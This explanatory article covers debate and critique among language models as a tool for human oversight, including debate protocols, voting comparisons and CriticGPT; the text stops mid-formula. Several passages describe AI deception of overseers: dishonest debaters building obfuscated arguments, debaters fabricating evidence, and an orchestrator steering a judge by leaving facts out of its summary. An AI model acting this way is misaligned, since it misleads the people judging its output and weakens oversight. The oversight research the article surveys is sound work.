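# Orchestrating debate and critique between language models under human oversight

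## What an orchestrated exchange is and who takes part

In an orchestrated exchange, one language model runs an argument between other language models and reports the outcome to a person. The arguing models may defend rival answers to a question, or one may look for faults in what another has written. The model in charge assigns the roles, decides who speaks next and what each model reads, and ends the argument. People set up these exchanges either to help someone assess an answer they could not check alone or to get a better answer from the models. Researchers call both uses "debate" and regularly cite evidence about one to support the other.

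### Models, prompts and instances

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text and then refine it to answer questions and follow instructions, as explained in the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The text that a user or another program gives the model is the prompt. The context is everything the model can look back on while it writes, including the prompt, any documents that came with it and the conversation so far. Anthropic likens the context to a "working memory". A model arguing about a contract can use only the clauses in its context and whatever general knowledge of contracts it has from training.

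An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model share the same training, but neither has access to the other's context unless someone passes text between them. Separate contexts are enough for them to take opposite sides. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains why with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so many objects stay possible until the questions rule them out. On this account, roles work the same way, because the model could continue the text as any number of characters and the prompt narrows the choice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which introduced itself as a researcher when its prompt described it as one.

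A model can argue a side only because it was instructed to. The debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns the model one of two opposing statements, makes persuading the judge its goal and forbids it to concede. An argument written under that prompt is not evidence of what the model would answer if asked directly.

The instructions given to models partly determine how heated a debate is. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, a model ended on the option it had started with.

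### The roles in a contract dispute

Suppose a company wants to get out of a software contract early. Clause 14 lets the customer terminate if the supplier misses its service target in two consecutive quarters. The supplier missed it in the last quarter of one year and the first quarter of the next, but the parties renewed the contract on 1 January, between the two quarters. The company's lawyer has one afternoon to review the ninety-page contract, so she asks a model to run a debate on whether clause 14 permits termination.

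That model is the orchestrator. It starts two more instances, gives both the contract and assigns each a side. These are the debaters, models that argue for an answer they chose or, as here, were assigned. The debater for termination argues that the two quarters are consecutive on the calendar and that the renewal carries all existing terms forward. Its opponent cites clause 3, under which every performance count restarts with a new term, so the customer can count only one missed quarter. The orchestrator asks the first debater to address clause 3, and it replies that the clause concerns fee discounts, as its heading shows. Another round produces nothing new. The orchestrator closes the debate and sends the lawyer a page with both readings and the clauses they rely on. She reads clause 3 herself and decides. The lawyer is the judge, the person or model that decides which side is right or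 whether an answer is acceptable.

The orchestrator might also have started a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's work without having to defend a rival answer. A critic could point out that headings have no legal effect under clause 1, so the reply about fee discounts needs better support. It would not have to argue that the company is stuck with the contract. Such criticism often runs one way, with no reply from the criticized model, and *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, does not count one-way feedback as debate.

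With more money at stake, the company might put the page before a panel of three lawyers. A panel is several judges who combine their verdicts by voting or discussion, and models can sit on one too. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several models each listed the faults in a long piece of mathematical reasoning before seeing the others' lists. In one version of the system, the models then argued over the lists.

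### Debate for oversight

The lawyer faces a small version of the problem that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out to solve in *AI safety via debate*, which is how a person can supervise a system whose answers that person can neither produce nor check. They proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the agent who gave the most true, useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues offered some evidence for this claim but left it as an empirical question whether it holds in any particular setting.

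*AI safety via debate* uses choosing a holiday as its running example. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than hearing every consideration for and against each place. If both play well, that line stands in for all the others.

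Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives an idea of how much this could buy. Replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a hint for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP. With two agents alternating, the question q gets the answer yes if there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that leads H to accept:

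∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some number, and there are far too many for the judge to count. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob picks out that half. Alice then splits it, Bob picks again, and a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number in about n steps. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and check whether the last number is prime.

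But Bob has to know which half is false, and in real arguments he does not always know. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano himself reported in 2020. The dishonest side builds a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest side cannot find a short rebuttal.

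Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2024 Anthropic study that tested debate in words. Model judges answered 76% of questions about a story correctly after hearing debaters that the researchers had trained to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. The newer *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker models do the same.

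In the original game, the agents chose their own answers and could choose the same one, so none of them had to lie. The game was a training method, and after training a model could answer without any debate. An orchestrated exchange, by contrast, uses the debate itself to work on a live question, and somebody often assigns the sides.

### Debate for answers

The other purpose dates from May 2023, when two groups had models debate to produce better answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of one model the same question. Because text generation involves some randomness, the copies can give different answers without being told to disagree. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and after a few rounds they usually agree.

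In one example, two copies of a model count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculates 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other makes an algebra mistake and gets 225. After reading the correct solution, it changes its answer to 560, still with a mistake about the emeralds, and a round later to 595. With three copies and two rounds of debate, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school word problems.

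Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, noticed that a model reviewing its own work tends to keep the answer it has settled on, right or wrong. They therefore used prompts to set up an affirmative and a negative side. When asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius, a single model says three and repeats that answer on reflection. In the debate, the negative side points out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, so the answer is four. On 200 trick questions of this type, the method raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 26% to 37%, while the stronger GPT-4 reached 51% without debate. Those models are long out of date, and later evaluations that Qian reviews often found that debate had no reliable advantage over one well-prompted model or repeated independent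 attempts.

The two purposes need different evidence. Debate for answers succeeds if the models' joint answer is right, even if no onlooker could have told, whereas debate for oversight requires a judge who knows less than the debaters to reach the right verdict, even if neither debater changes position. So if models solve more word problems after reading each other's work, that does not show that the lawyer would spot the wrong reading of clause 14. If she only wanted a better memo, the orchestrator could drop the assigned sides and let both instances revise.

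### Who runs the exchange and who judges it

A judge decides the verdict, while an orchestrator has process control, which is power over the question's wording, the roles, the speaking order, the flow of information, the stopping point and the summary. The lawyer made the decision about clause 14, but the orchestrator chose what went on her page. If it had left out clause 3, she might well have decided the other way, even though everything she read would have been true.

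Wang and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of power. In their debating version, the orchestrator, which they call a moderator, picks the next speaker, tells it what to address and decides when to stop, but never sees the mathematical problem or the reasoning under review. They argue that if it did, its opinions would influence whom it calls on and make it "a covert extra juror". The separation is only partial, since the moderator reads the jurors' arguments and writes up their consensus at the end. Their experiments did not isolate the effect of withholding the problem. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a judge with no process control. The judge rules that the challenge is valid, that the rebuttal is valid or that the point is unresolved. It makes no arguments and has no access to the debaters' personas.

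Often, though, one model both moderates and judges. The "judge" of Liang and colleagues also manages the debate and ends it, and its prompt begins "You are a moderator". Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the roles in *Meta-Moderator*. Their model reads the question and the latest round of answers, then either orders another round or stops and gives a final answer. Their argument has some force, because a model that can tell whether another round is worthwhile must have a fair idea of whether the right answer has already been given, and it needs little more to pick that answer. However, their training relied on questions with known answers. When a person is supposed to be the judge, a model with both roles has already picked a winner by the time it writes the summary.

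*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) describes an early system with a human moderator in charge. The moderator sets the topic and the level of "contentiousness" but contributes no arguments, and two models argue opposite sides. Contentiousness starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program divides it by 1.2 after each round to soften the tone. The models exchange rebuttals for at most a dozen rounds, moving to closing statements sooner if the quality of argument stops improving. Other models rate the arguments, and people make the final decision. Chang thought it extremely unlikely that two agents would settle on the same false premise. That seems optimistic when both agents are copies of one model, because they can share its mistakes. Motger and colleagues found that 81.5% of the designs they surveyed run a debate on a single model.

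A model now often takes the role that Chang gave to a person. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its programming tool. A user can ask for five instances to pursue rival explanations of a software fault and try to disprove one another, "like a scientific debate". A lead instance starts the others, writes their instructions and combines their findings. The others do not receive the lead's earlier conversation with the user. The user can read any instance's transcript, message it directly or stop it, but the tool does not ask for confirmation before the lead starts the others.

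Anyone who sets up an exchange like this first has to decide whether to hold it at all. The lawyer might do as well with a single model's memo and an hour's reading. If she does hold a debate, she has to decide who controls it and how much of the process to leave to the orchestrator. She also has to choose the oversight points, the places where a person decides, approves, inspects or can stop the run. Her debate has one at the end, and she might want another at the start to check how the orchestrator has worded the question. Last, she needs a way to tell whether the result is good. The chest of gems has a ground truth, an answer that anyone can establish without the debate, but Clause 14 may not have one until a court rules on it.

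## Deciding whether an exchange is worth running

The lawyer with the ninety-page contract has at least three cheaper ways to use a model than running an exchange. She can ask the strongest one available for a single answer. She can ask it to check and revise that answer, which is called self-correction. Or she can ask several separate instances and take the most common answer, a majority vote. In all three, no instance reads another's work. When debate is used to produce answers, majority voting has been the hardest of these alternatives to beat, and a fair comparison of the two starts with what each costs.

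### What the same budget buys

Suppose three agents answer a question, then twice read each other's answers and revise their own. At 500 tokens an answer (a token is a word or part of a word), they write 3 × 3 × 500 = 4,500 tokens. Nine independent answers have the same total length, so a fair test compares the debate with a vote among nine independent answers. If the debate is compared with a single answer, any improvement could come from writing nine times as much rather than from the discussion. A test that allows both methods the same amount of computation is called an equal-budget comparison.

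Reading costs money too. If the question is 200 tokens long, each agent reads 200 tokens in the first round. In each later round, it reads the question, its own last answer and two others, or 1,700 tokens. The agents read 3 × 200 + 6 × 1,700 = 10,800 tokens in total, while nine independent instances would read 1,800. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) lists the same price for reading and writing for one small rented model. At equal prices, the debate costs about as much as 22 independent answers. If reading cost a fifth as much as writing, the debate would cost about as much as 12.

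The debate and the nine-way vote both make nine calls, so each sends the lawyer's contract to a model nine times. Because the contract is long, the answers passed around add little to the cost. Anything an orchestrator reads and writes also counts toward the cost of the debate.

Extra votes are worth having when the voters err independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 73% of the time.

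### Pooling and communication

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) split debate into pooling, which means collecting several answers and taking the majority, and communication, which means the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. To measure pooling, they counted the votes before the agents communicated, then attributed any further change to communication. They ran five copies of a small model on 100 to 300 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and picking the better of two chatbot replies.

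The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the debates, each agent read every other agent's answer and revised its own twice before a final vote. The column for the other five benchmarks is a plain average of the published scores.

| Model and method | Arithmetic | Word problems | Other five | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | 81.4 | 87.1 | 67.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, debate | 76.0 | 88.7 | 70.3 | 73.8 |
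| Qwen2.5-7B, vote | 99.0 | 94.0 | 69.1 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one answer | 73.2 | 73.9 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, debate | 82.0 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote | 89.0 | 87.3 | 66.1 | 72.4 |

Voting scored higher on average than debate for both models, using five answers per question instead of fifteen. More rounds of debate made the results worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. A centralised version, in which one agent merged the others' answers each round, scored below a single model at every length tested, which is a reason to be wary of giving an orchestrator that job.

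However, most of the vote's lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, Qwen did slightly better with debate and Llama slightly worse, but with so few questions, a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference. The safer reading is that communication had no reliable benefit on most subjects and hurt performance in mathematics.

The pattern held when Choi and colleagues changed the models. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, got 75.7% of word problems right alone, 94.3% with voting and 94.0% with debate, so pooling answers accounts for the whole improvement. With three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting stayed within two points of each other on four benchmarks. Debate came out ahead, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the researchers gave the agents different professional personas and asked them medical questions.

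Earlier studies may have found that debate beat voting partly because of how they extracted answers. A program has to find each agent's final answer in its text, and a crude program misses some correct ones. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 work, debate beat voting on word problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

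### The martingale argument

*Debate or Vote* also gives a mathematical reason why debate might not help. Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale during a debate. This means its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. The weight on an answer, divided by the total, is the chance that the agent gives that answer. (Formally, the agent draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights.) After each round, the agent adds one to the weight of an answer for every time it reads that answer, its own included. Let S be the total weight, p the agent's belief in the correct answer, n the number of answers it reads and c the number of those that are correct. Its new belief is

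p′ = (S·p + c) / (S + n)

If the agents it reads hold the same belief p on average, the expected number of correct answers is n·p. Then

E[p′] = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

An agent with total weight 5, of which 3 is on the correct answer, has a belief of p = 0.6 in that answer. It then reads five answers. If four are correct, its belief rises to 7/10. If only two are, it falls to 5/10. On average three are correct, and the belief stays at 6/10. A single debate can change an agent's belief substantially, but the gains and losses cancel over many debates.

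A vote works differently. If N agents answer independently and each is right with probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is right is at least

1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if N agents each answer correctly with probability p above one half, and err independently, the probability that their majority vote is correct rises towards 1 as N grows. A second version of the theorem requires only that the correct answer be more likely than any other single answer. Voting therefore amplifies a small lead for the correct answer. Discussion leaves that lead unchanged, and it can also weaken a later vote because agents who have all read the same answers no longer err independently.

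The proof requires a fixed set of possible answers and agents who all reply at once. It also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief among those it reads. That condition holds for identical agents who all read one another, for agents who read nobody, and for closed groups of identical agents. It can fail if the agents form a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. When different models all read one another and start with equally heavy weights, the group's overall belief is the martingale, though individual beliefs may drift.

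The theorem's most important assumption is that an agent updates by adding one for each answer, however good or bad the reasoning that came with it. If agents could recognise a sound proof and give it extra weight, their expected belief in the correct answer would rise. Only experiments can show whether language models do this.

Choi and colleagues' own check gives mixed support for treating debate as a fair game. The average Qwen agent's accuracy on medical questions stayed at about 80% between the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is a poor fit. Neither result suggests that the agents were weighing reasons well.

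The researchers also tried steering the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that reached the correct answer kept it from then on, and accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires already knowing the answers, so they also tested two practical substitutes that nudged agents towards the previous round's majority. These raised Qwen's average to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

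### How a debate loses right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found a case where debate substantially lowered accuracy. They tested teams of ten copies of Ministral-3-8B, another small model, on school mathematics problems with the usual numbers swapped for large, awkward ones. A single copy solved 24.7% of the problems, and a vote over ten first answers solved 27.7%. After the copies had read one another's answers and revised twice, the vote solved only 20.7%. When each copy instead revised its own answer twice without seeing any other, the vote solved 48.3%, and the process used less than half as many tokens as the debate.

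Debating agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses, while those with a wrong answer found the right one only 10.7% of the time. On a third of the problems, the self-correcting team succeeded and the debating team failed. In 56% of those cases, most of the debating agents had been right at the start.

Ministral was the extreme case. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with debate and 61.0% with self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% and 41.0%, a gap that could be chance. In a control condition, Qwen agents read worked solutions to unrelated problems before revising, and they scored 63.2%. Most of the improvement over a single answer evidently came from having another try and a vote, and what the peers wrote about the problem added nothing measurable.

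"Self-correction" here means ten agents revising alone and then voting, so one chatbot asked to check its own work may not reach 48.3%. A single long answer can still beat debate with far fewer tokens. On hard university-level exam questions, one Qwen agent with room to verify its reasoning scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. On the awkward arithmetic, the long single answer scored only 43.5%, well behind the debate.

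Technical limits can also look like failures of reasoning. With a 350-token limit on the exam questions, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate replies were cut off before stating an answer. Raising the limit reduced debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. The token limit does not explain the arithmetic result, since fewer than 1% of those replies were unreadable.

**Conformity** is a model's tendency to adopt the view of the majority or of a confident peer, whatever the merits. On the exam questions, agreement within Qwen teams reached 90.1% after debate, against 81.7% when the agents revised alone, yet the debating teams were six points less accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents' answers matched the majority they had read up to 85.5% of the time. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because an agent may have reached the same answer on its own. The combination of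 more agreement and less accuracy is better evidence. In a smaller trial with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, agreement reached 96.5%, and no team changed its answer after the second round.

Copies of one model are unlikely to expose a mistake they all make, whether they vote or discuss. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 300 questions three times each, with every question requiring several linked facts. The three answers agreed on 127 questions and were wrong on 61 of those. Model judges can share errors in the same way. Mixing models helps only if the partners are good enough. A team of Qwen and Llama copies scored 33.7% when debating awkward arithmetic problems, while Qwen alone scored 58.8%.

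**Argument without revision.** Newer models seem prone to the opposite fault. In Qian's study of opinion questions, the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, seldom gave up their initial option. In another test, Qian secretly instructed one model in a pair to oppose the other. The other model reported disagreement far more often, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Keeping the same option is not a mistake on opinion questions, which have no right answer, and the study did not measure quality. It does show that frequent disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that a model reconsidered its answer.

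Qian suspects that models with the same prompt and similar knowledge can seldom offer a consideration that the others lack. The remedy would be to give them different documents or tools, but Qian did not test it.

### Evidence in debate's favour

The best case for debate comes from work that changes its rules. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three sets of instructions for two models looking for mistakes in another model's answers. The first told the models to win over a judge, the second to reach agreement, and the third to collaborate by supplying evidence the other had missed and conceding sound points. The collaborative version also filtered what reached the judge. A program checked that quotations matched the source word for word, the debaters pointed out possible weaknesses in their own claims,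 and the exchange did not take place if the models agreed from the outset.

The researchers scored each method on a scale with a maximum of 100, penalising missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.5 with collaboration, 82.1 with consensus-seeking and 62.1 with competition. GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two models, scored 81.0 alone. The gain from collaboration was small, but it remained when budgets were equal. At about 14,700 tokens, collaboration beat a vote over fourteen answers from either model. It also beat a vote over both models' answers that used 28 calls.

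For collaboration to help, the models had to be about equally good. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a weaker Mistral model, the pair scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini scored alone. A perfect combination of two different models would have removed 18% to 77% of the better one's errors, depending on the pair and the task, but collaboration achieved only part of that reduction.

Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain why competition performs poorly. Because debaters can say anything without penalty, the game has a worst-case outcome in which their messages carry no information about the truth and a perfectly rational judge ignores them. Debate can leave real judges worse off, because they may believe invented evidence. The proof also ranks collaboration above consensus-seeking and consensus-seeking above competition. That ranking is somewhat suspect because it compares competition's worst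 outcome with the best outcomes of the other two, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found exceptions to their own thesis. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 90.0% on the exam questions with debate, 87.0% with self-correction and 86.0% with a vote over first answers. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on the awkward arithmetic with debate and 50.0% with self-correction, though debate did worse for the same team on the exam questions. Each trial used only 100 questions per task, but these exceptions are reason enough to doubt that results from small models without extended reasoning settle whether debate helps the much stronger models now in use.

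### Picking the cases that need it

If debate helps on some questions and harms on others, it makes sense to save it for the questions it helps. Hu and colleagues tested how much this kind of selection could improve accuracy. They gave a single answer, a vote of three and a debate between two agents the same limit of 960 written tokens per question. On the linked-fact questions, Llama scored 39.7% with a single answer, 40.3% with a vote and 43.7% with debate. Picking a successful method for each question, whenever one existed, would have scored 57.7%.

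The hard part is deciding in advance whether a debate is worth running. Disagreement among the three votes seems like a natural signal, and the results for Llama show its uses and limits.

| The three votes | Questions | Debate fixed a wrong vote | Debate spoiled a right vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate seldom did harm, because the verdict before debate was rarely right. But 31 of the 47 questions on which debate helped had a unanimous or two-to-one vote, and on questions with those votes, debate spoiled slightly more verdicts than it corrected. No rule based only on the votes can separate the questions debate helps from those it harms. Ministral showed the same tendency more weakly, and the size of the effect is uncertain because Llama's last row has only two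 spoiled verdicts.

Holding a debate only when all three votes differed raised accuracy to 45.0% for Llama and from 49.0% to 50.7% for Ministral. Neither gain was statistically significant. When Llama's votes were unanimous, Hu and colleagues also asked it for one reason the answer might be wrong and whether it would change the answer. It changed the answer all 127 times, including the 66 times it had been right. The wording of the prompt may have caused that, but the question still didn't help choose which cases to debate.

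### When debate helps a judge

This doesn't settle whether debate is worthwhile for oversight, because a vote can give the lawyer an answer but no way to check it. Her alternatives to debate are to decide unaided or to hear from a single adviser. Researchers call the second option consultancy when the adviser is a model that argues for one answer unopposed.

According to Qian's summary, an early comparison by Kenton and colleagues, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), found that debate beat direct answers from the judge when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Without that advantage, the results were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit. Quotations from a hidden article give the judge new information. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, they can offer only better reasoning, which the judge has to recognise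 as better.

Elasky and colleagues (2026) find that criticism helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong. A critic without that advantage will object to correct answers and accept wrong ones about as often as the judge would, so the judge gains little from listening to it. This advantage is easy to test for in advance by having both classify answers whose correctness is already established and comparing their scores.

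Whether debate helps also depends on training. In the 2024 self-play work, training models to win debates made their judges more accurate, whereas most of the failures above involve models that had not been trained to debate. The judge matters too, since human judges have gained from debate where weaker models did not.

### A decision rule

1. Get one answer from the strongest model available. If a calculation, a program or a quick look at the source can check it, check it and stop there.
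2. If the answers are short enough to count, spend the debate's whole budget on independent answers and take the majority.
3. Hold a debate for answers only if the votes scatter, or if the models are about equally good and have different information. Keep the original vote, and try the procedure first on questions with known answers at equal cost.
4. Hold a debate for oversight if the debaters have information that the judge lacks and can quote it. Use a critic if it beats the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

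The lawyer's question passes the fourth test. The debaters have read ninety pages that she has no time to study, and she can check any quoted clause in a minute.

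## Setting the rules of the debate or critique

The lawyer has good reason to hold a debate, but somebody has to set the rules before the orchestrator starts it, because a rule made halfway through can favour the side its author has come to prefer.

### Who argues, and for what

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 60% of the time unaided, 78% after questioning a consultant and 88% after a debate. Model judges scored 48% unaided and 54% with a consultant. They became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The study had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so an adviser free to give its honest opinion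 might do better than these figures suggest.

Debate suits a question with two plausible answers, such as whether clause 14 permits termination, while critique suits work that can go wrong in many places, such as a program or a draft contract. Consultancy, in which the lawyer hears only one side, is the cheapest of the three and makes a useful comparison. If the lawyer judges just as well with consultancy as with debate, there is no reason to pay for a second debater.

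Khan and colleagues assigned the sides, so one model always argues against the popular answer, even if both would have given it. This matters because copies of a model share mistakes. However, one debater usually has to defend a false answer. Models that choose their own sides don't have to, and the exchange can end at once if they agree, as it does in the collaborative system of Chen and colleagues. Letting competitive debates end this way raised their scores, but they still scored lower than collaboration for every pair of models. Assigned sides seem safer for oversight because the lawyer has nothing to compare when the models agree.

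The debaters can be copies of one model or come from different developers. Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies make fewer of the same mistakes, which favours mixing them if they are about equally good. If the debaters are unequal, an argument may win only because the better model made it. When Khan and colleagues matched different models, they had the models swap sides and argue again, then averaged the results.

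### Turns, rounds and length

In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so neither can tailor its argument to what the other writes in that round, and neither goes last. But each side must wait a round to reply, and points made in the last round get no reply. Taking turns removes the delay, but one side then goes last, and speaking order can sway a verdict.

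Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tested what changes when models can read each other's responses sooner. Three small models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation, over two rounds and with five repeats. In one version, each model read what the others had already written in the same round. In another, each read only responses from the previous round. A third version added a judge model, which ranked the forecasters after the first round, silenced the lowest-ranked one and tended to let the best speak earlier. In a fourth, the models read nothing from each other.

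| What each model read | Replies taking a stance on a peer | Difference in wording | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same round | 32.0% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Previous round | 28.2% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Previous round, with ranking and silencing | 25.6% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Nothing | – | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Convergence here means the proportional drop in the variance of the forecasts between rounds. Ranking and silencing produced significantly more convergence than any other version, but fewer replies to peers than same-round reading. Same-round and previous-round reading showed no statistically clear difference on any measure, and reading the previous round did not clearly increase convergence over reading nothing.

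Silencing a model may narrow the spread simply by removing a dissenter. The study also measured only whether the forecasts agreed, not whether they were accurate, so it provides no evidence that convergence is good. Quick agreement would be bad for the lawyer, who wants both readings of clause 3 tested.

Khan and colleagues ran three rounds and capped the transcript at 900 words, which gave each debater 150 words a round and a consultant 300. The cap keeps the amount of reading equal between debate and consultancy, and counters model judges' tendency to favour longer arguments. Chen and colleagues found that extra rounds lowered scores in competitive debate and left scores in collaboration about the same. Fixing the number of rounds stops the orchestrator from ending the debate when its preferred side is ahead.

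### Concessions, private notes and quotations

A debater that isn't allowed to concede has to find something to argue even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that fabricated evidence and overconfident claims dominated their competitive debates. Swapping one judge model for another also changed competitive debate's score by about 23 points out of 100, but changed collaboration's by less than a tenth of a point. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to doubt pure opposition. They prove that in some artificial problems, cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, while opposed debaters can't learn them at all.

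Telling models to reach agreement can lead them to settle disagreements with little regard to which of them is right, as happened in Chen and colleagues' consensus-seeking debates. A sensible rule is to let a debater concede a point while still defending its side.

Khan and colleagues gave each debater a scratchpad that no other participant could read. A debater can use it to plan, or to find weaknesses in its case without revealing them to its opponent. The judge can't read it either, so it is worth saving a copy in case someone later investigates the debate.

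The rule on quotations may be the most valuable one for the lawyer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. A match proves that the words are in the contract, but they may not mean what the debater claims, and the next sentence may cancel them.

Debaters can also make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination. The orchestrator saves a copy of each debater as it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate since then, so it can't pick the meaning that has become most convenient. This is easy with language models, because the orchestrator only has to restart the model from its saved context.

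### Critique, step by step

In a full critique, a generator writes something and a critic lists its faults and where each one is. The generator then replies to each fault, and a person or a judge model decides which are real. Requiring a location makes the list checkable. For example, "the error handling is weak" is hard to check unless the critic also says which lines have the problem.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model at OpenAI to write such lists for computer code. The model, CriticGPT, quoted passages and commented on each. One task asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT objected that folders with similar names would also pass. For example, /safedir-old starts with /safedir.

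Researchers need code with known faults to measure how many a critic catches. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. Raters then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

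On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. The human reviewers were experienced contractors who typically spent fifty minutes on a task, but they didn't always know the programming libraries involved. On naturally occurring bugs, the paper reports a 63% preference for model critiques over human ones. The OpenAI announcement gives the same 63% as a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes.

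CriticGPT also invented faults, and did so more often than people. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by searching through 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and keeping the one with the highest total:

predicted rating + λ × number of passages quoted

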